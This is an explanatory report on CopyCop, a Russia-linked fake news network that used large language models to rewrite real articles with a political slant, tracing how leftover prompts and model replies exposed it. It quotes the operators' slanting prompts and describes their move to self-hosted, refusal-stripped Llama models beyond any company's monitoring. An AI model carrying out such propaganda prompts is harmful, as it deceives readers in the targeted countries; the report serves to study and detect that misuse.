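# Leftover AI prompts in the articles of the Russia-linked CopyCop network

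## The CopyCop network and how it was discovered

CopyCop is a network of fake news sites, very likely run from Russia, whose operators used AI to rewrite articles from real outlets and give many of them a political slant. Some of the rewrites were published with the operators' instructions to the AI, or the AI's answers, still in the text. Insikt Group, the research division of the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, named the network in its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, published on 9 May 2024. Two researchers at Clemson University had found the same kind of mistake five months earlier, on an older site belonging to the same operation.

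An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion in a target country, usually while hiding who is behind it. The method is older than the internet. The Clemson report *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes a Soviet case from 1983, in which a newspaper that the KGB had set up in India printed a letter, supposedly by an American scientist, that blamed AIDS on a US biological warfare laboratory. KGB propaganda could later cite the newspaper. The KGB had to found and run a real paper to do this, while CopyCop's operators needed web hosting and a large language model.

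A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that writes, rewrites and translates text according to instructions, called prompts. Someone can write a single prompt and have a program send it to the LLM with each of thousands of articles in turn. An LLM's output often includes a remark to the user (a "model reply"), for instance about what it changed or declined to do. "Leftover text" means any prompt or model reply that the operators published by mistake inside an article.

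### The sites

In spring 2024 the network had about twelve sites. The Boston Times, the Miami Chronicle, the Chicago Crier and a fake San Francisco Chronicle posed as American city papers. The London Crier, the London Chronicle, the British Chronicle and Great British Geopolitics were aimed at Britain, and Infos Indépendants at France. The operators invented a history for at least some of the sites. The Miami Chronicle's page title advertised Florida news "since 1937", although its domain dates from 28 February 2024.

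The count of twelve is slightly uncertain because Recorded Future gives two lists of twelve that differ by one entry. The first includes a fake BBC site, and the second instead includes a web forum called XposedEm. Neither list includes New York News Daily, which the analysts treat elsewhere as part of the network.

By March 2024, the operators had uploaded a total of more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on DCWeekly, the older site where the Clemson researchers began. Most of the sites were then less than three months old. New articles appeared on each site about every 60 minutes, and most of the sites followed the same pattern through the day. Based on this regularity and the leftover text, the analysts judged it very likely that software did part of the writing and posting.

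Much of the material was ordinary national news, politics and crime. The US election coverage was slanted against Democrats, and the coverage of Ukraine relied heavily on Russian sources. More than 300 articles on New York News Daily alone cited the Russian state news agencies RIA Novosti or TASS.

### From a Cartier receipt to DCWeekly

Linvill and Warren illustrate the operation with one false story. On 30 September 2023 a YouTube account with no other videos posted a clip of a woman who said she had worked at Cartier in New York. She showed a receipt for $1.1 million and claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent the money there. Two days later the story appeared on a news site in Burkina Faso, then on several others in Africa, including Nigeria's The Nation, which listed it among its sponsored content. More than three dozen Russian outlets then carried it.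 The Italian news site Open established that the woman lived in Saint Petersburg and had never worked for Cartier. Linvill and Warren found only one outlet with an apparently American readership, DCWeekly, that had carried the story.

DCWeekly looked like a small right-leaning Washington paper with seventeen writers, none of whom appear to have existed. The Cartier story was credited to Jessica Devlin, but the photograph beside that name showed the author Judy Batalion, who had nothing to do with the site. By mid-November 2023 DCWeekly held over 40,000 stories, all taken from elsewhere. For the first two years the operators copied articles, at various times from Reuters, CNN, the Daily Mail, the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. They hid the origin by search-and-replace, so The Gateway Pundit's founder appeared as "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft".

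On 20 September 2023 a different sort of story began to appear, at a rate of over a hundred a day. These stories were around 200 words long, and their wording matched nothing else online, but most carried the same pictures as a Fox News story of the same day. Linvill and Warren suspected that an LLM was rewriting Fox News, and the leftover text confirmed it. They estimate that this text appeared in less than 1% of the stories, but the matching pictures extend the finding to most of the batch.

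The Clemson report, published on 15 December 2023, described both the network and the leftover text before Insikt Group did. Recorded Future itself credits Clemson with first identifying CopyCop, as does The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024).

Technical records linked DCWeekly to John Mark Dougan. When the site relaunched in April 2021, it shared an internet address with his personal website, two sites selling his books and a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech. An early registration record listed the owner as "Mark Dugan". DCWeekly and Falcon Eye Tech also used the same security certificate, and the first author account on both sites was named "Devlin". Linvill and Warren note that Kyle Ehmke, a threat-intelligence researcher, had already pointed out such connections on Twitter. The New York Times' *Once a Sheriff’s Deputy in Florida, Now a Source of Disinformation* (2024) reports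 that Dougan, a former deputy in Palm Beach County, left for Moscow in 2016 after FBI agents searched his home. He received asylum and became a Russian citizen in 2023.

New sites followed in early 2024. McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, was watching for them. *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes a site called the Chicago Chronicle that lasted two weeks and had AI error messages at the ends of its articles. On 7 March, the New York Times reported that the Clemson researchers had connected DCWeekly to the Chicago Chronicle, the Miami Chronicle and New York News Daily. According to Recorded Future, the newspaper also linked the new sites to remnants of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin had owned. Insikt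 Group could not confirm this link and found only that CopyCop sites had promoted a foundation that Prigozhin had formerly financed.

In April, Microsoft described the same way of spreading stories, from planted video to fake site to social media, and named the Russian group behind it Storm-1516. Some later writers use the names Storm-1516 and CopyCop interchangeably, while others use CopyCop only for the websites.

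### How Insikt Group tied the sites together

By May 2024, it was still unclear how many of the new sites belonged to the same network. Insikt Group's main contribution was to determine this from how the operators had set up the sites.

The analysts started by looking at the certificates that sites need to encrypt their traffic. A single certificate can cover several domains, and unrelated owners have little reason to share one. One certificate covered DCWeekly, a site called ClearStory and an address at Falcon Eye Tech. A second covered three of the American sites, and a third covered three of the British ones. The analysts now had three groups of sites, but the certificates did not link the groups to each other.

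The link came from Matomo, a free program that counts visitors to websites. Pages on the CopyCop sites made each reader's browser report the visit and a number identifying the site to a Matomo server at that same Falcon Eye Tech address. The analysts sent the server requests with different numbers. It accepted the numbers 1 to 12 and returned an error for invalid ones, so it was probably tracking twelve sites. The analysts identified all twelve by checking which number each site sent.

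| Tracking number | Site | Domain registered | Certificate shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DCWeekly | current site running since April 2021 | ClearStory, Falcon Eye Tech |
| 2 | ClearStory | online by October 2023 | DCWeekly, Falcon Eye Tech |
| 3 | Miami Chronicle | 28 February 2024 | none reported |
| 4 | Infos Indépendants | 27 January 2024 | none reported |
| 5 | British Chronicle | 22 February 2024 (re-registered) | London Chronicle, Great British Geopolitics |
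| 6 | London Chronicle | 21 February 2024 | British Chronicle, Great British Geopolitics |
| 7 | Great British Geopolitics | 21 February 2024 | British Chronicle, London Chronicle |
| 8 | False San Francisco Chronicle | 19 March 2024 | Boston Times, Chicago Crier |
| 9 | Boston Times | 19 January 2024 | Chicago Crier, false San Francisco Chronicle |
| 10 | Chicago Crier | 20 March 2024 (re-registered) | Boston Times, false San Francisco Chronicle |
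| 11 | London Crier | 25 March 2024 | none reported |
| 12 | XposedEm (forum) | 4 April 2024 | none reported |

The servers' physical location was harder to find because most of the sites sat behind Cloudflare, a service that hides a server's real address from visitors. The analysts still traced the British Chronicle and a second Falcon Eye Tech address to a server on the network of a Moscow telephone company. The server displayed the title "The Boston Times" and had earlier carried the name of the false BBC site. Someone had used that site to smear Mike Wendling, a BBC journalist who had reported on Dougan and DCWeekly in December 2023.

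The operators seem to have read the report. According to The New York Times, 103 new sites appeared in the two days after one of Recorded Future's May publications, all on a server in California. One of the company's researchers saw this as an attempt to hide the Russian connection. By the end of the month, Sadeghi had a list of 167 domains, some of them still empty.

### Who was behind it

Recorded Future was less confident in its more political conclusions. It judged that the same people "almost certainly" owned the twelve sites and that the network was "very likely" operated from Russia, although the summary at the front of the report uses only "likely". It considered it only "a realistic possibility" that Russian government bodies gave the network strategy, support or oversight.

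That caution was reasonable given the evidence. The certificates, the Matomo server and the Moscow machine are good evidence of common ownership, and they point to Dougan. The evidence for a state role was mostly that CopyCop and other Russian sources repeated each other. CopyCop sites promoted InfoRos, a supposed news agency that the analysts attribute to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. CopyCop stories were spread by Russian diplomatic accounts and by accounts tied to Doppelgänger, a separate Russian operation known for cloning the sites of real news outlets. But a Russian embassy has its own reasons to share a story that embarrasses Ukraine's president, whoever wrote it. Sadeghi thinks it "defies logic" that Dougan could have worked as he did in Russia without state support, but months of looking turned up no concrete evidence of funding or control. Insikt Group later reported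 that the GRU was paying for the network's LLM servers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda*.

Dougan has consistently denied working for Russia, but his account of the sites has changed. Two days after the New York Times article of 7 March 2024, DCWeekly published a rebuttal. According to Recorded Future's summary, Dougan said in it that he was a US citizen, that he owned the new domains, and that they were not part of a Russian influence operation. When NBC News asked him about the sites in late May for *Russian disinformation sites linked to former Florida deputy sheriff, research finds* (2024), he said, "Never heard of them."

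The March text is an awkward thing to hold Dougan to, since its byline was that of the invented Jessica Devlin and its stilted style suggested AI. It did end with a contact address at Falcon Eye Tech, though, and when The New York Times sought a response, it was Dougan who answered, two days later. A friend of twenty years, Jose Lambiet, also told the newspaper that Dougan had admitted in January to creating the sites. (Lambiet added that Dougan tends to make things up.)

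### Rewrites and hand-made stories

The sites carried two kinds of article. Nearly all of the 19,000 were rewrites, in which an LLM reworded and often slanted a real report from an outlet such as Fox News, Al Jazeera or the French newspaper La Croix. The underlying event had usually happened. The operators also published a much smaller number of invented stories, such as the Cartier purchase. Linvill and Warren found twelve on DCWeekly between August and December 2023, each of which featured a supposed witness on video and had first appeared on an obscure news site abroad. In March 2024 the Boston Times falsely claimed that President Zelensky's plane was smuggling cocaine out of Argentina, and shortly afterwards the London Crier falsely claimed that he had bought Highgrove, King Charles's country house.

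The rewritten articles made the sites a plausible place to publish invented stories. Dougan had explained the principle in a 2016 social media post, which Sadeghi quotes: "A fake-news site is nothing without real news." He added that a false story blends in when the front page has enough real stories and photographs.

Recorded Future calls the invented stories "human-produced". People did think them up, but some also involved AI. For example, the Miami Chronicle published a fabricated recording of two American officials discussing who should replace the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Sadeghi describes the audio as AI-generated.

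The leftover text comes from articles that an LLM had rewritten or translated, so it is direct evidence about most of the network's output but only indirect evidence about the invented stories. For those, researchers had to rely on other evidence, such as the discovery that a supposed Cartier employee lived in Saint Petersburg. For the Highgrove story, they had a message Dougan wrote to Sadeghi on 31 March 2024, before the London Crier article was online: "Just wait until you hear that High Grove house was sold to Zelensky."

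## The prompts and model replies left in the articles

Recorded Future printed four examples of leftover text in its May 2024 report, one prompt and three model replies.

The prompt comes from Great British Geopolitics (gbgeopolitics.com). It begins "Please rewrite this article taking a conservative stance" and asks the model to oppose the liberal policies of President Emmanuel Macron's government and side with working-class French citizens. The analysts found it in more than 90 articles on that site, all reworked from reports by La Croix or TV5Monde, a French-language broadcaster. They thought the operators probably had a separate prompt for each source, which makes sense because an instruction about Macron would not suit a Fox News story about a Florida execution. Sadeghi also quotes the prompt, with two words swapped, and BBC Verify, in an article kept in the AI Incident Database, reports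 that its opening words appeared on finished stories.

The first reply appeared at the end of a Miami Chronicle story of 16 March 2024 about NATO's "outdated weapons" failing Ukraine. The headline credited this view to The National Interest, an American magazine, but the operators had taken the story from the Russian news site Gazeta.ru, which published it the same day. TNW's *LLMs have become a weapon of information warfare* (2024) quotes the reply's closing note in full: "This translation has been done in a conservative tone, as requested by the user." The "user" is whoever ran the LLM, or the program that person wrote.

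The second reply, on New York News Daily, is a partial refusal. It mentioned instructions about tone and context, professed a commitment to unbiased translation, and ended: "I have omitted the requested cynical tone and biased context from the translation." The operators published the translation without the slant they had requested and left the refusal in. Recorded Future does not name the source article. Linvill and Warren had found a similar refusal on DCWeekly, under a story of 19 October 2023 about explosions in Ukraine. Several other DCWeekly notes described an article as impartial without mentioning any instructions. In those cases, Linvill and Warren could not tell whether the model had declined to add bias or the operators had not asked for it.

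The last reply is the most informative because it lists who and what was to look good (Republicans, Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia) and bad (Democrats, Joe Biden, the war in Ukraine, "big corporations, and big pharma"). The tone toward the US government, NATO and American politicians was to be cynical. Linvill and Warren quote a nearly identical list, without Kennedy or Russia, from a DCWeekly story of 9 October 2023 about Hamas rocket attacks. Recorded Future does not name the site or source article for its version, so it is unclear whether the operators reused the prompt on their new sites or both lists come from DCWeekly.

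### Later examples

Leftover text was rarer on the sites that the operators set up after the May report. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), published that June, interprets this as a sign that the operators were trying to hide their use of LLMs. It also describes more than 250 articles, on 58 sites, with headlines that included "Special Report:" and a two-digit number. Stories about the same event, such as the delayed launch of NASA's Starliner spacecraft, had different numbers. Insikt Group judged that an LLM had likely left this text behind. This is weaker evidence than the notes above, because the headlines contain no instruction or remark to a user, and an ordinary script that numbers its output could have produced them.

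The evidence was much clearer on franceencolere.fr ("France in anger"). The site had promoted a fake page of Macron's party that offered 100 euros to people who voted for the party in the parliamentary election of 30 June 2024. Valentin Châtelet of the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) downloaded every article on the site through an interface that its publishing software, WordPress, offers to other programs. His *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) reports prompts in at least 237 of the 5,486 articles. More than 200 articles contained the instruction about Macron.

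Châtelet says these prompts were in French, and his English version differs slightly in word order from Insikt Group's, as a translation might. The prompt on Great British Geopolitics was in English, according to The Economist's *A Russia-linked network uses AI to rewrite real news stories* (2024). The operators may have written it in both languages, or the model may have translated it along with the article.

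Most of the 237 articles with leftover text were dated February or March 2024, and most of the site's content was reposted from infosindependants.fr, which had gone offline after Recorded Future's first report. The operators seem to have moved their archive to a new address without removing the leftover text. New leftover text appeared from 30 June, when articles began to open with "Here is a short title for the article".

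DFRLab and Recorded Future disagree about which operation infosindependants.fr belongs to. Châtelet treats franceencolere.fr as a possible new phase of CopyCop but cites Recorded Future for the claim that infosindependants.fr was likely part of Doppelgänger. Recorded Future's May report, however, lists infosindependants.fr under CopyCop and discusses Doppelgänger as a separate operation. The site's number on CopyCop's Matomo server supports the May listing.

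The mistakes continued into 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) quotes a model's reply from an article of 19 February 2025 on bayoucity.news, another fake American outlet. The reply restates the task of rewriting a text, keeping all the details and formatting the result as JSON, a structured format that programs can read. It also includes a notice that the model could not visit websites and would rely on its knowledge up to January 2023. Another reply restates much the same task, but with an objection that the text "appears to be a mix of different ideas and topics" and a question about what the user wanted.

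The third example from 2025 comes from Silver City News. In June the site ran an "exclusive" about supposedly leaked NATO intelligence on a huge impending Russian attack. Two remarks at the end described the article as a "rewrite" and its tone as "objective and factual". Recorded Future counts Silver City News among the few new American sites that carried the network's own stories as well as borrowed news. The operators had therefore put at least one of the network's own stories through an LLM, although the word "rewrite" implies an earlier version, which someone may have written by hand.

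### How the text reached the page

The examples fit a simple process, parts of which Insikt Group could see on the sites and parts of which it had to infer.

| Step | What the analysts observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Copy an article and its picture from a real outlet | Matching content, pictures and filenames | Software collected the articles |
| Add a prompt | The Macron prompt in over 90 articles | Each source had its own prompt |
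| Send both to an LLM | Replies addressed to a user | The model was very likely OpenAI's |
| Post the output under an invented byline | Uploads about once an hour | Software did at least some of the posting |

The evidence for the first step comes from the articles' images, not from text a model wrote. Insikt Group noticed image files on the Boston Times with Cyrillic names, which turned out to be headlines from Gazeta.ru. When the analysts traced images back to major news sites in this way, the accompanying article was almost always a translation of the one on the same page. The filenames show where a story came from, but not how the operators translated it.

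Researchers could still use pictures to trace articles to their sources after leftover text became rare. On 17 May 2024 two of the new sites, Flyover Beacon and the Harrisburg Chronicle, ran a story about Senator John Cornyn and a terrorist threat. The headlines and wording differed, but Recorded Future found the same picture on both sites, and its filename contained the headline of an Epoch Times article from the day before. DFRLab matched pictures on franceencolere.fr to Le Figaro in the same way. Some of the French originals were behind a paywall, so Châtelet suggests that the operators may have been paying for subscriptions.

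An LLM may also have helped to choose the articles. Linvill and Warren found three DCWeekly stories that ended with a "Score Explanation", in which the model scored the story 75 for importance and explained why. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues presume in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that the operators published the highest-scoring stories, either automatically or after looking at the scores. The sites' menus suggest that the operators then sorted articles by origin. Sadeghi found sections called "Fox Politics Rewritten" and "Russian Publications Rewritten", which would fit Insikt Group's guess about separate prompts.

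Model replies end up in the articles because the model returns its remarks together with the article, and the person or program posting the output posts all of it. Prompts are harder to explain because they are part of the model's input. Linvill and Warren attribute the prompts on DCWeekly to the model sometimes reciting part of its instructions. Châtelet's examples point to another cause. On franceencolere.fr, the prompt sometimes appeared beside unchanged text from La Croix. In those cases, the rewriting had apparently failed, and the operators' system had published the input.

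It is unclear whether a person or a program posted the articles. Insikt Group's analysts first describe the replies as paragraphs that someone had likely copied from an LLM's interface, which suggests that a person did the work. Two pages later, they judge that software did part of it. The leftover text alone cannot settle the question, since an employee pasting hundreds of articles would make the same mistakes. The hourly uploads are better evidence of automation, but WordPress can also release articles on a schedule after a person has loaded them.

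The replies from 2025 are stronger evidence of automation. People rarely ask for JSON when chatting with an LLM, but programmers ask for it so that software can extract the headline and body and put each in the right place. When the model answered in ordinary sentences instead, the software seems to have published them as news. The reply describing a "mix of different ideas and topics" would also make sense if a program had scraped a jumbled web page and sent it to the model.

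Probably no one read the articles through before they were published. On the first day of large-scale rewriting at DCWeekly, the prompt's demand for cynicism turned a weather report into "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee: Profiting off Fear and Misery". A story about a 9/11 remembrance ceremony was rewritten in a similar tone. Linvill and Warren think such failures may have led the operators to introduce the scoring.

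### What leftover text can prove

The wording of the Macron prompt shows plainly what its writer wanted, so a verbatim prompt is the best evidence of intent in the collection. It does not show that the resulting article followed the instructions. Where the prompt appeared beside an unaltered La Croix report, the instructions had clearly not been carried out.

A model reply is less reliable, because an LLM generates an account of its instructions the same way it generates any other text, and the account can be wrong. In the Silver City News story, for example, "objective and factual" is a strange description of an article built on a supposed leak. The New York News Daily refusal is also hard to rely on, because checking whether the model really removed the cynical tone would require comparing the article with its source, and Recorded Future reports no such comparison.

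There is better evidence for the list of heroes and villains, which is probably right in substance even though the exact wording of the prompt remains unknown. The list appeared in at least two separate notes, and invented instructions would be unlikely to include both DeSantis and "big pharma" twice. It also affected articles that contained no leftover text. Linvill and Warren found dozens of DCWeekly stories about the Israel-Hamas war with cynical asides about big corporations and drug companies, which had nothing to do with the events. In one note, the model wrote that these topics came from the instructions and were "not directly relevant" to the story.

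The leftover prompts and replies show that an LLM handled a particular article, but they don't identify who used it. The case against Dougan rests on the technical records. A shared prompt can suggest that two sites have the same operators, but sites also copy from each other. The prompts on franceencolere.fr prove little by themselves about who ran the site, because most of its articles came from an older one.

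Leftover text also doesn't show how much of the output came from an LLM. The 90 articles on Great British Geopolitics are less than 0.5% of the 19,000 on the network, and that is a minimum even for leftover text, since it counts one prompt on one site. On franceencolere.fr the share was about 4.3%, roughly nine times as high. These figures measure how often something went wrong, and a single faulty script could account for most of the difference, so they don't show that the French site used more AI. After May 2024 the mistakes became rarer, but the rewriting continued.

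Châtelet's data suggest roughly how much such counts miss. He searched the articles on franceencolere.fr for the names of France's ten leading newspapers and found 52 articles that cited at least one. Fourteen seemed to contain the prompt, and the other 38 appeared to be successful rewrites with no leftover text. The sample is small and leaves out any rewrite careful enough to remove the newspaper's name, so the ratio may not hold for the rest of the site.

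### Whether the model was OpenAI's

Recorded Future says in its May report that "many additional markers" indicated "very likely use of OpenAI's LLMs". It does not list the markers, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

The New York News Daily reply contains the phrase "as an AI language model", which many people know from ChatGPT. The phrase doesn't reliably identify the model, because other companies' models produce similar ones. For example, one of the confused replies from 2025 contains the words "As an AI chatbot", and by then Insikt Group believed that the operators were running versions of Meta's Llama on their own servers.

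The other is a note under a DCWeekly story of 20 September 2023 about Senator Tammy Baldwin, which describes the article as "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Wack and colleagues name GPT-3 as the site's model based on this note, but this too is a model's description of itself. Recorded Future warns in its 2025 report that a model can be inexact about even its own knowledge cutoff, and the same caution should apply to its name and version. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and had released newer models by the time of the Baldwin story. The note is reasonable evidence that the site used an OpenAI model, but weak evidence that the model was GPT-3.

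Press accounts differed in how certain they were about the claim. The Economist wrote that the model was "most likely" OpenAI's. Later in May, The New York Times stated as fact that Dougan had filled the sites with the help of ChatGPT and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, without giving the technical evidence. OpenAI is best placed to check, since it can search its own records for the Macron prompt, but neither newspaper nor TNW printed a response from the company.

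## Later evidence from article collections and the operators' records

By 2025, searching OpenAI's records for the Macron prompt would have revealed less about the network, because the operators had apparently stopped depending on any AI company. An early account of this change came from leaked documents. The Washington Post's *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (2024) describes more than 150 of them, mostly covering March 2021 to August 2024. Catherine Belton, who wrote the article, reported that a European intelligence service had obtained the documents and that they showed a GRU officer funding Dougan. Some of the payments came after his sites began having trouble reaching Western AI systems. The sites had presumably used such systems until then, which is consistent with Insikt Group's judgement that the model was OpenAI's, but would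 be equally consistent with another Western company's model.

### Models on the operators' own servers

Recorded Future concluded in September 2025 that CopyCop was very likely running versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on its own servers. Other developers had altered these versions to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Running an LLM on one's own server requires no account with an AI company, so no company can monitor the use or stop it.

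Much of the evidence comes from Dougan himself. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training without Western bias. He mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model and said he had asked TASS for articles to train on. In June he told French media that he did not rely on commercial AI services, and a script he showed on camera uses a program that runs models locally.

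Dougan tends to make things up, so the analysts' own findings are better evidence than his claims. In March 2025, a domain tied to him, darkpulsar.ai, had a login page for a chat program that people use with self-hosted models. Two months earlier, it had carried the slogan "Shining information to websites worldwide, like a pulsar beacon."

The evidence for particular models is weaker. Insikt Group named two candidates, Dolphin and Lexi, but its wording weakens from "likely" to "potentially" within two pages. It picked them because they were the most popular uncensored versions of Llama on two download sites, which is weak evidence of what one man in Moscow had installed. The other clue was the January 2023 cutoff date in the Bayou City article, which doesn't quite match the March 2023 cutoff that Recorded Future gives for the underlying Llama model. Recorded Future also calls both candidates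 versions of Llama 3.1, although their full names refer to the older Llama 3.

The change probably made the models worse at following instructions, which can happen when a model is altered so that it stops refusing. Recorded Future thinks this made it harder for the operators to avoid publishing leftover text. The models had sometimes declined to add the slant in 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 examples are mostly failures to produce the requested format.

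### Leftover text in a whole collection

Most of the earlier examples were found by chance or came from a single site. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) searched a larger collection of 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites, dated December 2024 to December 2025. They compared these with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects, from 12 sources that the newspaper group Ouest-France made available. The CopyCop sites were disappearing while the team worked, so the collection includes only articles that were still online. It is public, so others can check the findings.

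The researchers gave each article to Qwen3.6, a Chinese LLM, and asked it to look for traces of prompts or model replies. Qwen flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites and sorted them into three groups. In 115 articles, a model commented on its task, for example by noting that the original did not mention Macron. In 81, a model wrote as an invented persona, usually an "expert with over 30 years of experience". The remaining 42 contained fragments of English, such as "But may be que".

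The comments are the best evidence, because they resemble the model replies that researchers had found in 2023 and 2024. The personas appeared mainly on one site, in articles about data breaches and online scandals, so a single prompt may account for most of them. English fragments are weak evidence of a prompt, since a model can switch languages without repeating an instruction. One of the paper's examples, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also the standard wording of a WordPress subscription form, so a program that copied a whole web page could have picked it up without an LLM. Leaving out the English fragments lowers the share to 7.4%, and counting only the comments lowers it to 4.3%.

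All these figures depend on one AI auditor, Qwen, whose decisions Icard and colleagues did not compare with those of human readers. They call the counts approximate. Even the lowest figure is well above DCWeekly's share of under 1%, and it matches the share of articles with prompts on franceencolere.fr in 2024. Leftover text had become rarer on the sites the operators launched just after the May 2024 report, but it was common again on these French sites.

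### The ten-point checklist

One article, about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, opens with a model's point-by-point report on ten instructions. The first four were to extract the source article, rewrite it in French, change the wording while keeping the substance, and name no other media. The next five were political. The model was to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, focus on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them, and speak positively of Putin. The tenth was not to write about people the source did not mention.

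The instruction about Macron and the sympathy for Russia both resemble the leftover text of 2023 and 2024, so the political aims seem to have survived the change of model. But the checklist is poor evidence of what the model did. Its fifth point lists a direct condemnation of Macron as added, with the words "We firmly oppose". In the article, which the paper reproduces in full, those words introduce a rejection of conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The article does praise Putin, crediting him with a "clear-sighted and objective vision".

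Icard and colleagues took the checklist and the other comments as confirmation that the operators applied the same instructions throughout the collection. They then looked for the effects of those instructions in their measurements.

| Instruction | Measurement | Press | CopyCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and reword an article | Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | nearly 10% |
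| Name no other media | Quotation score | .32 | .11 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders | Subjectivity | .48 | .54 |
| Same as above | Objectivity | .74 | .55 |
| Focus on French economic problems | Negative tone | lower, steady | higher, rising |
| Praise Putin | Not measured | – | – |
| Add no people | Not measured | – | – |

The quotation score is the share of sentences that contain a quotation. With a score of .11, a CopyCop article of 14 sentences, the median length, would have one or two such sentences, while a press article of 18 sentences would have about six. The subjectivity score depends on how many vague or evaluative words a text contains. The objectivity score compares factual markers, such as names, dates and amounts of money, with markers of opinion, including "I" and "we".

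The differences are clear, but the checklist explains them only loosely. An instruction to name no other media would remove "told Le Monde", but a minister's words could stay in quotation marks. A model that paraphrases its source would drop quotations even without that instruction. Shared sentences are weak evidence of an LLM, because DCWeekly's operators had filled the site with copied text before they used one. CopyCop scored lower than the press for objectivity in 19 of the 20 most common topics, but the exception was the Epstein scandal, the topic of the article in which the checklist appeared.

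The two collections also differ in several ways at once, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. One is propaganda, probably written by machines, from 84 fake sites, and the other is ordinary journalism by people from 12 real sources. A third collection, of news that an LLM had rewritten without political instructions, would have helped separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the rewriting.

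Of the patterns in the articles, the change in tone looks most like the effect of a prompt. The CopyCop articles scored as more negative than the press on all three AI models that the team used to measure sentiment. On the one built specifically for that purpose, they also grew more negative towards the end. A model prompted to criticise the government, whatever the subject, could produce this pattern by adding a hostile conclusion. One sentence in the collection blames Macron's government for making the economic situation worse by ignoring thefts of high-end bicycles.

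### A test of which model wrote the articles

Icard and colleagues also tested Insikt Group's claim about Llama using RAIDAR, a method another research team published in 2024. The method is based on the assumption that an LLM asked to improve a text will change it less if an LLM wrote it, because the wording is already close to what the model would produce. If Llama wrote the CopyCop articles, it should change them less than it changes articles by journalists.

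The researchers measured the similarity between each original and its rewrite:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

An edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one character, and the formula uses the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. If a model changes "The army retreats" to "The army retreated", that counts as two edits, because it replaces the "s" with an "e" and adds a "d". The longer version has 18 characters, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. With nine edits it would have been 0.50.

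Seven models rewrote every article seven times, with a slightly different request each time, such as "Polish this text in French". Three belonged to the Llama 3 family: Insikt Group's two candidates, Dolphin and Lexi, and Meta's own Llama 3.1. The other four, which nobody had suspected, served as a comparison. They were Mistral, from the French company of the same name; Zephyr, built on Mistral; Google's Gemma; and an older version of Qwen.

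All three Llama models edited the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as the hypothesis predicted. But so did Mistral and Zephyr, and Mistral showed the largest difference. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma edited the CopyCop articles more.

This result is compatible with Insikt Group's attribution, but it does not single out Llama. Icard and colleagues suggest that the operators may also have used Mistral models, or that the Llama and Mistral families are similar enough to react alike. The second explanation assumes less, since the method was designed to distinguish machine-written text from human text, not one model from another. The effect was also small, with an article's collection accounting for only about 2% of the variation between texts. Because the team tested no OpenAI model, the results can't show whether the operators had stopped using one.

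### Who paid

Articles can show what the operators asked a model to do, but rarely who paid for it. In May 2024, Insikt Group considered Russian state support only a realistic possibility. By September 2025, Recorded Future thought it very likely that Dougan ran the sites with support from the GRU and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. It also reported that the GRU paid for his LLM servers, but it cited The Washington Post and the US Treasury for this, so its report is not independent evidence of the payments.

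The Treasury made its case in a sanctions statement in December 2024. Sanctions statements give a government's conclusions but omit most of the intelligence behind them, and the Treasury may have relied on the same documents as the newspaper. French officials were more cautious. VIGINUM, the agency that monitors foreign digital interference for France's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), published a report on Storm-1516 in May 2025 with a section heading that describes the operation as "potentially" coordinated by a Russian intelligence service. VIGINUM also found, according to Icard and colleagues, that operators used generative AI to reword press articles for the sites, but it did not name a model.

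Much more material appeared on 10 November 2026, when hackers published files from Dougan's computers. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front"; Bernhard, 2026) describes chats, emails, documents, photographs and browser data from the files. Bernhard's newsroom, the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV, and the Russian exile outlet The Insider saw the files before publication. CORRECTIV spot-checked them and compared them with other data where it could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the files. The source who gave CORRECTIV access said the files were incomplete.

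The Canadian columnist Justin Ling, who had exchanged messages with Dougan for years, found those conversations in the files, which is a further check on their authenticity. Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises Ling's column in the Toronto Star, attributes the hack to a pro-Ukrainian group calling itself BORSCHT. These checks make a wholesale forgery unlikely, but they can't rule out that someone removed or altered individual files, and a group that takes a side in the war would have a motive to do so.

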